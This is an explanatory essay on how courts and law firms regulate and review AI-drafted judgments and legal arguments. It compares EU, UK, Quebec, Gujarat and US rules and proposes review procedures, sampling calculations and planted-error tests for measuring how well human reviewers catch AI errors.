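In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German credit agency had scored a woman who was then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that, on this view, neither company would owe her the protection of Article 22. It considered how much the score determined the outcome, and did not set a minimum amount of review or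 find that the lender's staff had done nothing.

A party could try to extend this reasoning to a draft judgment that a judge nearly always signs. The analogy is imperfect because a judge with a draft and a case file has far more to examine than a lender with a score, and because a high approval rate could mean that the drafts are good. Article 22 protects only individuals, and a separate directive covers criminal proceedings.

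*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation that a person can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

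A perturbation test produces this kind of information, which comes closer to showing faithfulness than what most rules on AI require. But it does not show that the result was lawful. For example, an explanation that a higher income would have changed the outcome does not establish whether the law allowed income to be considered.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

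The new provisions restrict solely automated decisions mainly where they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may make other significant decisions automatically if they tell the people concerned and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to claim that one was.

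The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister may make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. The reference to profiling is useful for a bail recommendation but less so for a draft judgment about the meaning of a contract clause, which may involve no profiling. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" is more helpful because it suggests that a person who only checks the citations after the outcome is fixed was not involved in taking the decision.

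### What the AI Act asks of courts' tools

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. Its high-risk category includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete case. Recital 61 gives as reasons the risks of bias, error and opacity and the possible effect on the right to a fair trial. The category covers tools used by courts or on their behalf, and tools used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not cover a program that drafts arguments for a law firm, even if the program writes the same text.

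The European Commission's text of *Article 6* exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must meet one of four conditions, for example that it performs only a narrow procedural task or a task preparatory to an assessment. "Preparatory" could cover almost everything a judge reads before deciding, so the Commission has published draft examples in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*:

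| System | Status in the draft examples |
|---|---|
| Drafts the reasoning or result of a judgment | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts and suggests how precedents apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a judgment the judge has written | Exempt |
| Compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it does not address | Exempt, if it suggests no answers |
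| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Outside the category |

Whether a product is high-risk depends on all its stages together. A tool that extracts facts from similar claims could be exempt as preparatory, but it is high-risk if it also finds earlier decisions and suggests text for a new decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, so adding a reviewer does not change a system's classification. The guidelines were still a draft in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

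The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a clerk who pastes a case into a general chatbot may be using a system that nobody has classified as high-risk. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose can take on the duties of a provider, but it is unclear whether one clerk's improvised use would be enough.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* sets out the oversight that a high-risk system must make possible. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

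- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

A judge who understands the limitations of a system that drafts judgments would know that its database might omit last month's decisions. Interpreting the output correctly could mean recognising that the stated reasons may not have produced the answer. The judge can make real use of the power to override the system only if there is time to write a different judgment. Article 14 does not require anyone to open the cited cases or look for the best objection, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires two people to confirm some remote biometric identifications, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not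 draft judgments.

A provider could respond to the AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias by putting a warning on the screen, but a judge who reads it may still trust the draft too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the provision for placing the duty mainly on providers, when design and working conditions both cause the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A court could do this without giving them any extra time.

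These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in courts and the other uses on the same list, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Until then, a European court that wants rules for reviewing AI drafts must find them elsewhere or write its own.

### Quebec and Gujarat

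Quebec's four levels of court adopted common rules in August 2026. Global News reports that the rules came after the newspaper La Presse found in March that a judge's decision cited non-existent case law, raising the possibility that the judge had used AI.

The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* state that judges should not use generative AI for substantive legal reasoning, or to assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome of a case, or write the analytical part of a judgment. Judges may consider it for limited tasks, such as finding information in a specified document or summarising testimony descriptively, provided they check the result against the source. The guidelines rule out using it even to correct the language of draft judgments, partly to protect the secrecy of deliberations.

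These are recommendations, although parts of the text are worded as prohibitions. A tool may help with "descriptive selection", which means reproducing what someone said or wrote and in what order, but only the judge may carry out "normative selection", which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. The distinction is difficult to apply because a two-page summary of 200 pages of testimony omits nearly everything, and choosing what to omit requires some view of what matters.

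An annex comes closer to a method of review. Its questions cover whether the judge formulated an analysis before consulting the tool, avoided starting the reasons from generated text, and kept a record of the earlier analysis. Such a record would show whether the judge had an independent view to compare with the output. However, the annex is not binding, and judges may ignore it.

The High Court of Gujarat, in western India, issued a stricter policy in April 2026 for its own staff and the district courts. The tax-law site TaxGuru reprints it. The policy forbids using AI to determine or "substantially influence" any finding of fact or law. It also forbids using AI to write or substantially compose a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". Breaking the policy counts as misconduct.

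OpIndia, a news site, presents the phrase about later review as part of the ban on influencing findings, but in the policy it is part of the separate clause on composing judgments. This makes little practical difference because the ban on influence also has no exception for reviewed work.

The same policy creates a harder problem by permitting AI to extract the ratio decidendi of a case, identify precedents and interpret statutes, subject to verification. Suppose a tool reports that courts have read "vehicle" to exclude bicycles, and the judge verifies the cases and agrees. The policy allows this research, but the research may have substantially influenced a finding of law. The policy also permits an AI-generated outline for a judgment while banning AI from "judgment preparation". Its prohibitions override its permissions, so a cautious judge might avoid research that the court meant to allow.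 LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026) reports that Gujarat's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, has said the aim is to preserve public trust, not to prohibit AI.

The policy is more precise about citations. The reviewer must compare every AI-generated citation and legal proposition with the full text of the original, and must not treat correct formatting as evidence that a case exists. Anyone relying on a summary must first read the document it summarizes. Staff must record their use of AI in research notes and tell the judge about it. These rules would have helped Wingate's chambers, but none of them would help a judge decide whether a verified precedent is a good analogy.

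### Rules that allow drafting with verification

American federal courts are more permissive. In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance, which the office's director, Robert Conrad, described in a letter to Senator Grassley that October. The guidance allows courts to use and experiment with AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding a case. Users should independently verify all AI-generated content, and they remain accountable for work done with it. Individual courts may set their own rules.

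As Conrad described it, the guidance does not rule out an AI draft that a judge verifies and adopts. The instruction to "verify all content" is clear for a quotation or a date, but less clear for a sentence such as "the purpose of the rule is to protect pedestrians", which a judge cannot confirm by checking a database.

Lawyers who file papers in these courts have a separate duty under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing or presenting a paper, a lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that the factual claims have or are likely to have evidentiary support, and that the legal claims rest on existing law or a non-frivolous argument for changing it. This duty covers the reasoning as well as the citations, but the standard is low, because an argument can be non-frivolous and still lose to an obvious objection. The standard suits advocates better than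 judges, since an advocate's opponent can raise the objection, while a judge's draft should already have answered it.

The guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts generative AI as a potentially useful secondary tool and tells judges to check the accuracy of its output, but it advises against using public chatbots for legal research and analysis. A judge who ignores that advice remains fully responsible for the result, but the guidance does not explain how to test the analysis.

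Other courts have set similar limits. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that the court allows supportive uses of AI but excludes generative AI from judicial decision-making. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without public consultation, according to Mondaq. However, rules for judges may not cover law clerks, who do much of the drafting. In a survey by Canadian Lawyer, only three Canadian courts reported having rules on how clerks may use these tools.

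### Responsibility without a method

Each regime gives the reviewer a different object to examine:

| Rules | Authorities and facts | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Consider all relevant data | No specific check | Reviewer must be able to change it |
| UK data law | No specific check | No specific check | Human involvement in taking the decision must be meaningful |
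| AI Act, Article 14 | Interpret the output correctly | No specific check | Reviewer must be able to override it |
| Quebec | Check against the source | Judge does it without AI | Judge decides without AI |
| Gujarat | Compare with the full original text | Judge does it, though AI may assist research | Judge decides without AI |
| US federal guidance | Verify all AI-generated content | Covered by "all content", with no method | Do not delegate the decision |
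| England and Wales | Check accuracy | Advice against public chatbots for analysis | Judge is responsible |

The most detailed duties concern legal authorities and facts, which a reviewer can check by comparing the draft with a source. The rules on results mostly protect the reviewer's power to disagree with them. The rules on the reasoning that connects the authorities and facts to the result either reserve that reasoning for the judge or leave the reviewer to work out how to check it.

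Assigning responsibility is still useful because someone has to answer for the text, and a judge who knows this may read more carefully. The Quebec guidelines rule out blaming the tool for an error, and the Gujarat policy rejects the use of AI as a defence. But responsibility applies after somebody discovers an error, and signing a text personally doesn't teach a reviewer how to recognise a weak analogy.

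Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* reports that a state tax officer in Gujarat admitted in 2026 to using AI for an order that relied on non-existent and irrelevant judgments. Looking up the citations would catch the non-existent judgments but not the irrelevant ones. The officer was already responsible for his orders, and the High Court then directed the tax authorities to follow instructions on AI use, with contempt of court as the penalty for breaking them.

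### Whether a ban is safer

The argument for a ban starts with the weakness of human review. Experiments suggest that people miss many errors that can be caught only by understanding a rule, and a finished draft may anchor reviewers' views before they begin checking it. Telling judges to be vigilant may not help. A judge who writes the reasons without AI can't be misled by an AI draft, and the public knows whose reasoning it is reading. The Quebec courts add that a machine is not accountable and cannot understand the human context of a case.

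Supporters of assisted drafting reply that delay also harms people. India has about 50 million pending cases, according to Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts* (2026), and a correct judgment may be of little use to someone who waits ten years for it. Unaided judges and staff also make mistakes, as the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles found. The errors in assisted drafting should therefore be compared with those a court makes without AI.

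Let $b$ be the share of AI drafts with a material error, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate and $h$ the share of unaided judgments with a material error. If reviewers correct the errors they catch and add none of their own, reviewed drafting leaves fewer errors when

$$b(1-c)<h$$

With the earlier hypothetical figures of 5% and 60%, errors would remain in 2% of judgments. A ban would then reduce errors only if judges working without AI made them in less than 2% of cases. Courts rarely know any of these three numbers. Judges may also make different kinds of errors with AI than without it, and one flaw in a widely used tool could affect thousands of cases in the same way.

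The available trials don't settle the question. In the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteer judges used nine AI tools for 98 days for tasks such as editing, translating and searching legal codes. Most wanted to continue, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision, though people do not always notice such influence. On 90 test questions, the legal research tools scored between 7.8 and 9.0 out of 10, and the citation tool produced a hallucination. The judges were not allowed to use the tools to draft judgments, and the published summary gives no figures for delay or for errors in decisions.

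The pilot does provide some evidence about compliance. The court started it partly because several judges were already using AI without supervision. A ban may lead judges to hide their use, and a colleague who doesn't know that AI wrote a paragraph has no reason to check it for the errors AI tends to make. Permissive rules can also fail if judges don't disclose their use, but such rules give honest judges less reason to hide it.

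A ban seems most justified for credibility and open-ended judgments about the outcome, where a reviewer has no source to compare with the draft. For an undisputed debt claim with a fixed list of requirements, a clerk can check each one against the file, and AI drafting may save a lot of time. The European Commission's draft examples would permit a system that drafts decisions in small claims or payment orders but would treat it as high-risk. Quebec's guidelines advise against using AI to write the reasons for such a decision, and Gujarat's policy forbids it, however simple the claim.

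## Designing a review that can find errors

A court or law firm can turn the duty to review into a written procedure. In the procedure below, reviewers do their own thinking before they read the AI draft. Evidence supports some of the steps, but apparently no one has tested the whole sequence with lawyers.

1. Before opening the draft, the reviewer reads the main documents in the file and writes down a provisional answer, with the reason for it.
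2. The reviewer names the legal method that governs the question and the sources that count.
3. The reviewer opens the draft, finds the ground on which the conclusion most depends, and checks it first.
4. The reviewer looks for the best argument against the conclusion.
5. The reviewer accepts, amends or rejects the draft and writes down why.

In the case of the driver whose windscreen shattered a year after she bought the car, a reviewer who reads the file before the AI draft might note that the glass maker is probably not liable, because the car maker fitted the glass and could have inspected it. The draft concludes that the glass maker is liable under *Donoghue*. The reviewer can then go straight to the chance of inspection, where the two analyses differ. A reviewer who read the draft first might never have considered who fitted the glass.

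### Writing down a view first

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents software for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and academic papers. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before the program shows them the AI's. It then displays the two side by side and highlights the differences, along with the AI's justification, the supporting extracts and the relevant guideline for each criterion.

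Zhang and colleagues expect this to let reviewers verify the AI's claims without redoing the entire evaluation. But reviewers have already done their own evaluation by then, so it mainly saves them from searching for the evidence. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the program on a simulated peer review of one research paper and did not measure how many errors people caught with it.

Experiments outside law give a better idea of the benefits and drawbacks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants relied less on wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that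 reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found another drawback to recording provisional findings before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who did this agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer first may make people less willing to reconsider it, as well as more independent of the AI.

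The provisional note should therefore be short and name its weakest point. Even a reviewer who doesn't know the area can write "depends on whether anyone inspected the glass" and then check whether the draft answers that question. For a routine claim with a fixed checklist, the note may not be worth the time.

### Where to spend the time

Taking a minute to name the method before reading the draft can save the reviewer an hour. If the case depends on a treaty, for example, the reviewer will already know that a delegate's speech can't support the argument by itself.

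The reviewer finds the most consequential ground by asking of each ground whether the conclusion would still hold without it. In the windscreen draft, the conclusion fails if the reading of *Donoghue* is wrong, so the reviewer does the full source check on that reading first. The calculation of the driver's medical costs is better left until last, because a tired reviewer may approve whatever remains at the end and an error there matters less.

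Reviewers need material from outside the draft to search for a contrary argument. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle". He mentions a New York judge who found that AI-generated filings often ignored controlling decisions of the state's appeal courts. Williams's claim is slightly too strong, because an opponent's brief or a citator may reveal a missing case. The provisional note helps too, by supplying search terms that did not come from the draft, here "opportunity to inspect", which could lead to *Evans*.

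Accepting a draft should also require written reasons. In the emissions trial, people objected to fewer of the AI's figures when objecting required more typing. If a reviewer must write a paragraph to reject a draft but can accept it with one click, the reviewer has an incentive to accept it. Requiring two sentences on what the reviewer checked and which objection came closest to justifying rejection would make the effort more equal.

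### Who decides that a case is easy

Few courts could carry out all five steps for every draft. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which Williams quotes, lets lawyers vary the amount of checking with the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis" for relying on the tool.

The stakes and the difficulty of the law are separate reasons for a deeper review. One possible scale looks like this:

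| Case | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, settled law | An undisputed invoice for €300 | A clerk checks each requirement against the file |
| Low stakes, open law | A €300 claim under an untested consumer rule | All five steps, since many similar claims may follow |
| High stakes, settled law | An eviction for unpaid rent | All five steps, with every fact checked against the file |
| High stakes, open law | A prison sentence under a new offence | All five steps by two people working separately |

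Linna and Linna suggest starting with simple, high-volume disputes. They sketch a system for consumer claims, such as those under €10,000. It first screens each claim by subject, amount and jurisdiction, and it sends a case to a person if the facts conflict or its confidence in them is low. In complex litigation, they would use a language model only as a "sparring partner" for the judge or lawyer.

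It is useful to send a case to a person when the tool reports low confidence, but a case shouldn't skip review just because the tool is confident. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of Indian law, reported confident error rates of 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules from before an amendment, and its average self-rated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. A tool that has missed an exception will probably also classify the case as easy, because the exception was what made it hard.

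The court should therefore write the criteria for an easy case before any drafting starts, and someone with no target for clearing cases should apply them. The tool may move a case up to a deeper review but never down. Either party should also be able to move a case up by pointing to a disputed fact or an open question of law. Defendants who never respond, as in most of the Los Angeles debt cases, won't use that right, so the court also needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone objecting.

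### Samples and second reviewers

The court can give the full review to a random sample of the drafts that passed the light check. It should draw the sample after the first reviewer has signed off, so that nobody knows in advance which drafts will get the full review.

Suppose reviewers examine 100 drafts this way and find no material error. If 3% of all the drafts contained one, a sample of 100 would still miss them all about 5% of the time, because

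$$(1-0.03)^{100}\approx0.05$$

The court can be 95% confident only that the rate of flawed orders is below about 3%. Even that assumes a full review catches every error. If it catches 60% of errors, the limit rises to 5%, or 500 flawed orders in 10,000.

Williams doubts that such statistics work for generated text, because lawyers use them to check software that searches a fixed set of documents, whereas every generated document is a separate piece of writing. He is right that 100 good orders don't prove the next one is good. But a batch of 10,000 finished orders is also a fixed set, and a random sample can estimate how many of them are bad. The estimate stops applying when the developer updates the model or the court gives the tool a new type of claim.

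A second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. In the earlier example, half the errors were slips (82% caught) and half were misapplied rules (31% caught), so one reviewer caught about 57% overall. If two reviewers' misses had nothing to do with each other, together they would catch 81%. But both are weak on the same type of error. Even if they work independently within each type, they catch

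$$\frac{(1-0.18^2)+(1-0.69^2)}{2}\approx0.75$$

and still miss nearly half of the misapplied rules. A second reviewer who knows the field well would add more than another generalist.

The second reviewer must also actually check the work. The law firm alert *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (Duane Morris, 2026) describes *Lnu v. Blanche*, in which unlicensed law graduates prepared arguments and the supervising lawyers did not ordinarily verify the citations. The briefs contained nonexistent cases, and the appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* reports on a discrimination suit against the software company Workday, in which a federal judge held that supervisors who remain on the case fail in their duty if they don't question defective filings, even if they neither draft nor sign them. To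 stop each reviewer from relying on the other, the second should start from the file and write a separate note before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

### Escalation and the record

The radiologists who had committed to a view asked for fewer second opinions, so escalation should not depend on the reviewer feeling unsure. The procedure can send a case to a more senior person automatically when:

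- the provisional view and the draft reach different results and the reviewer ends up adopting the draft's;
- two reviewers disagree about the law;
- the draft conflicts with an authority that binds the court;
- the reviewer strikes out a main ground but wants to keep the conclusion.

The last trigger would have applied to the corrected Mississippi order. The senior person should get the competing arguments without being told which one came from the AI.

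An appeal court mainly needs published reasons that stand by themselves, with sources the parties can open. To record the system's part in the decision, Linna and Linna would log the prompts, the model version, the passages it retrieved, its outputs and the times. They would also note whether each cited version of the law was in force on the relevant date. If a party later shows that the database lacked an amendment, the court could use this log to find other affected decisions.

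The reviewer's part of the record should include the provisional note, the grounds checked, the changes made and the reasons for the final decision. Time stamps also help, because if somebody approved a 14-page draft after 40 seconds, that is strong evidence that the review was nominal. A long time on the page, however, doesn't prove that anyone was reading.

Parties will want to see all this, and judges have good reason to object. A provisional note is part of the judge's deliberations, which courts usually keep secret, and judges who expect an appellant to quote their first thoughts will write very cautious notes. A workable compromise is for the court to disclose which tool produced what and which sources it used, but keep the judge's notes sealed. An appeal court could then examine the tool's contribution without questioning the judge.

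### Planting errors to test the review

None of these safeguards measures how many errors a court's reviewers catch. To find out, someone can plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers report. Airports do something similar when they project fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags.

An editor takes a draft that experts have checked thoroughly and changes one thing, for example by stating a precedent too broadly, citing a repealed version of a statute or removing the strongest contrary case. The editor keeps a list of the changes and mixes the altered drafts with sound ones, which are needed to measure false alarms. Drafts from closed cases are safest, because no planted error can reach a live judgment, but the reviewers must not be able to recognise them.

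Researchers already test citation-checking software by planting errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) introduced 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. The best automated checker reached an F1 score of 68.8%, and all the systems did worst on real sources that the brief misrepresented. A court could test its clerks with similar excerpts.

A small test says little. To estimate a catch rate $p$ to within a margin $E$ at 95% confidence, the number of planted errors needed is about

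$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.6\times0.4}{0.1^2}\approx92$$

for a true catch rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 21 points, so a reviewer who caught 12 might really catch anything from about 39 to 81%. Separate estimates for invented cases, misapplied rules and omissions would take nearly 300 planted errors. Few reviewers will ever see that many, so a court would have to combine the results of several people and accept that the average may hide a weak reviewer.

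The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones in the same drafts, the drafts probably contained about 50 real errors (30 ÷ 0.6), and the reviewers missed about 20. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the editor plants mostly invented case names, which are easier to catch, the reviewers will look better than they are.

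Planting too many errors may make reviewers more alert than they would be with a tool that rarely fails. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A court should therefore plant errors rarely and run the test for months.

Employers can also use the results to reward reviewers for something other than speed. *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong, warns that reviewers whose employers mainly reward speed will tend to approve work without properly checking it. But if employers counted only the errors caught, a reviewer could get full marks by flagging everything.

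### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Thorough review takes time, and time is what most lawyers hope to save with AI. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so that the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He gives two reasons for the need to verify, which are that models have no grasp of whether their statements are true and that users can't see how they reached an answer. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a blog post named after the paper, gives the formula:

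$$\text{net value}=\text{efficiency gains}-\text{verification costs}$$

The formula itself is hardly controversial. The disputed claim is that the second term grows to match the first, and Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls that a hypothesis. A time budget shows what it depends on. The figures here are invented, for a memorandum with 20 authorities:

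| Minutes spent on | Without AI | AI and a quick check | AI and a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional view and method | Part of the research | 0 | 60 |
| Finding or checking authorities | 240 | 40 | 160 |
| Searching for contrary authority | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Writing or generating the draft | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| Corrections and reasons | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 480 | 75 | 385 |

The quick check saves 405 minutes, but it only confirms that the cases exist, so it would miss a misread or omitted precedent. The full review saves 95 minutes, or about 20%, but some drafts will fail it. If replacing a failed argument takes another 240 minutes, the average saving disappears when about 40% of drafts fail (95 ÷ 240). On these figures, the paradox holds only for a tool whose drafts fail at least that often.

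Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a post on a Canadian legal blog, objects that verification is part of a lawyer's job, since lawyers also check memoranda from juniors. This is a good reason to compare the totals, as the table does, rather than count all checking as extra work caused by AI. The post adds that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data, that people make mistakes too, and that some litigators have long relied on cases they never read. A lawyer replied in the comments that searching for a nonexistent case can take a long time, a problem that textbooks and citators don't cause.

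According to Slaw, it is also unfair to judge AI by chatbots that no lawyer should use for research, or by old studies, but two papers weaken that objection. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Who Checks the Citations?* found no consistent fall in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT.

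In the Los Angeles experiment, the best measurement so far, the AI assistant saved the students time even with their checking included, which is evidence against a general paradox. Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT Sloan, argues that biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI work, but the experiment suggests that better evidence displays can shorten it. However, the students were mostly checking facts. There is no comparable measurement for arguments about what a rule means, where Yuvaraj's hypothesis is most plausible. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a similar distinction between low-stakes tasks, which need little verification, and core legal work, which needs a lot.

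### Lawyers who never draft

All five steps assume that the reviewer can recognise a bad argument. In *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a copyright case in New York, Judge Arun Subramanian worried about how future lawyers will learn to do this. He dismissed the self-represented plaintiff's complaint on 22 September 2026. Two days later he ordered the winning side's lead lawyer to declare whether anyone had used AI for a brief, and whether certain quotations and a citation came from unchecked AI output.

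After the lawyers answered, he imposed no sanctions. In his order of 29 September, he called the episode a "wakeup call" and required lead counsel, if they used AI, to confirm that every citation, quotation and legal proposition had been double-checked. He also warned clients against demanding AI-written briefs just to save money. He thought relying too much on AI may stunt young lawyers' development, and he suggested having people write the first draft. Duane Morris points out that this part of the order is only advice from one district judge.

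Lord Sales, a justice of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, made the same argument in a November speech, according to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026). He described how juniors read 50 cases and gradually develop a sense of which ones matter. He suggested that some lawyers may need to train without AI, and feared that people could slowly lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong.

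Other judges draw different conclusions. Jesse Furman, who sits on the same New York court as Subramanian, said in January that failing to use AI may one day be malpractice, according to Semafor's *New York judge flips the AI malpractice debate* (2026). Tripathi's *Use time saved by AI to train junior lawyers* reports that Tejas Karia of the Delhi High Court wants firms to spend the time AI saves on training juniors. These positions are compatible, since a junior can learn to draft without AI and then learn to use it.

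The worry is reasonable, but the judges support it with experience rather than data. In the Indian study's small survey of students, those who had repeatedly encountered fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. This may be because careful students notice more fabrications. More checking also doesn't necessarily catch more errors.

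Independent-first review gives reviewers some practice in legal analysis, because they have to analyse the problem before reading the draft. Duane Morris makes a similar distinction between human-first analysis and human-only drafting. But writing a two-line note teaches much less than writing a brief and having a senior lawyer criticise it in detail. A firm could compare juniors who spend their first year drafting unaided with others who spend it editing AI drafts, then test how well each group finds the same planted errors.

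### Who should test a system before use

A planted-error test measures how well reviewers find errors, but a court also needs to know how often the tool itself fails, preferably before buying it. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *There's No Free Benchmark* that legal AI lacks "legibility", meaning that for many commercial systems there is little public information about how they work or how well they perform. They call for public benchmarks, but also show how benchmarks can be "captured, watered down, and abused".

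Their title refers to the cost. Lawyers have to be paid to write and mark the tasks, and realistic test files are often confidential. The groups that could run such a review also have different incentives and limits. A developer knows the system best but profits from a good score, and could, for example, leave out areas of law where the system does badly. A law firm has realistic files but may not be free to share them, and has little reason to tell competitors what it learns. Academics are more independent but may lack access to expensive products.

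Guha and colleagues therefore recommend matching the method to the money available. With ample resources, a neutral public body could do the testing. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) names the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that already tests facial recognition, as one candidate. Testers with few resources should concentrate on areas where extra information would help most, such as bankruptcy or child custody, where people without lawyers are likely to turn to ordinary chatbots.

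A public body seems the best choice to test a tool that many courts use, provided that it keeps its test questions secret and renews them. Otherwise developers could train their models on the answers. It would also have to pay to retest the tool after updates.

At present this work often falls to people who have no means of doing it. Williams finds that under New York's rules, judges are left to improvise their own tests and legal aid programmes are told to track their own error rates. The court system approves AI tools, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular legal task. A court could learn from a public benchmark how often a tool misses a controlling precedent, but it would have to plant errors in its own drafts to learn how often its reviewers notice them.
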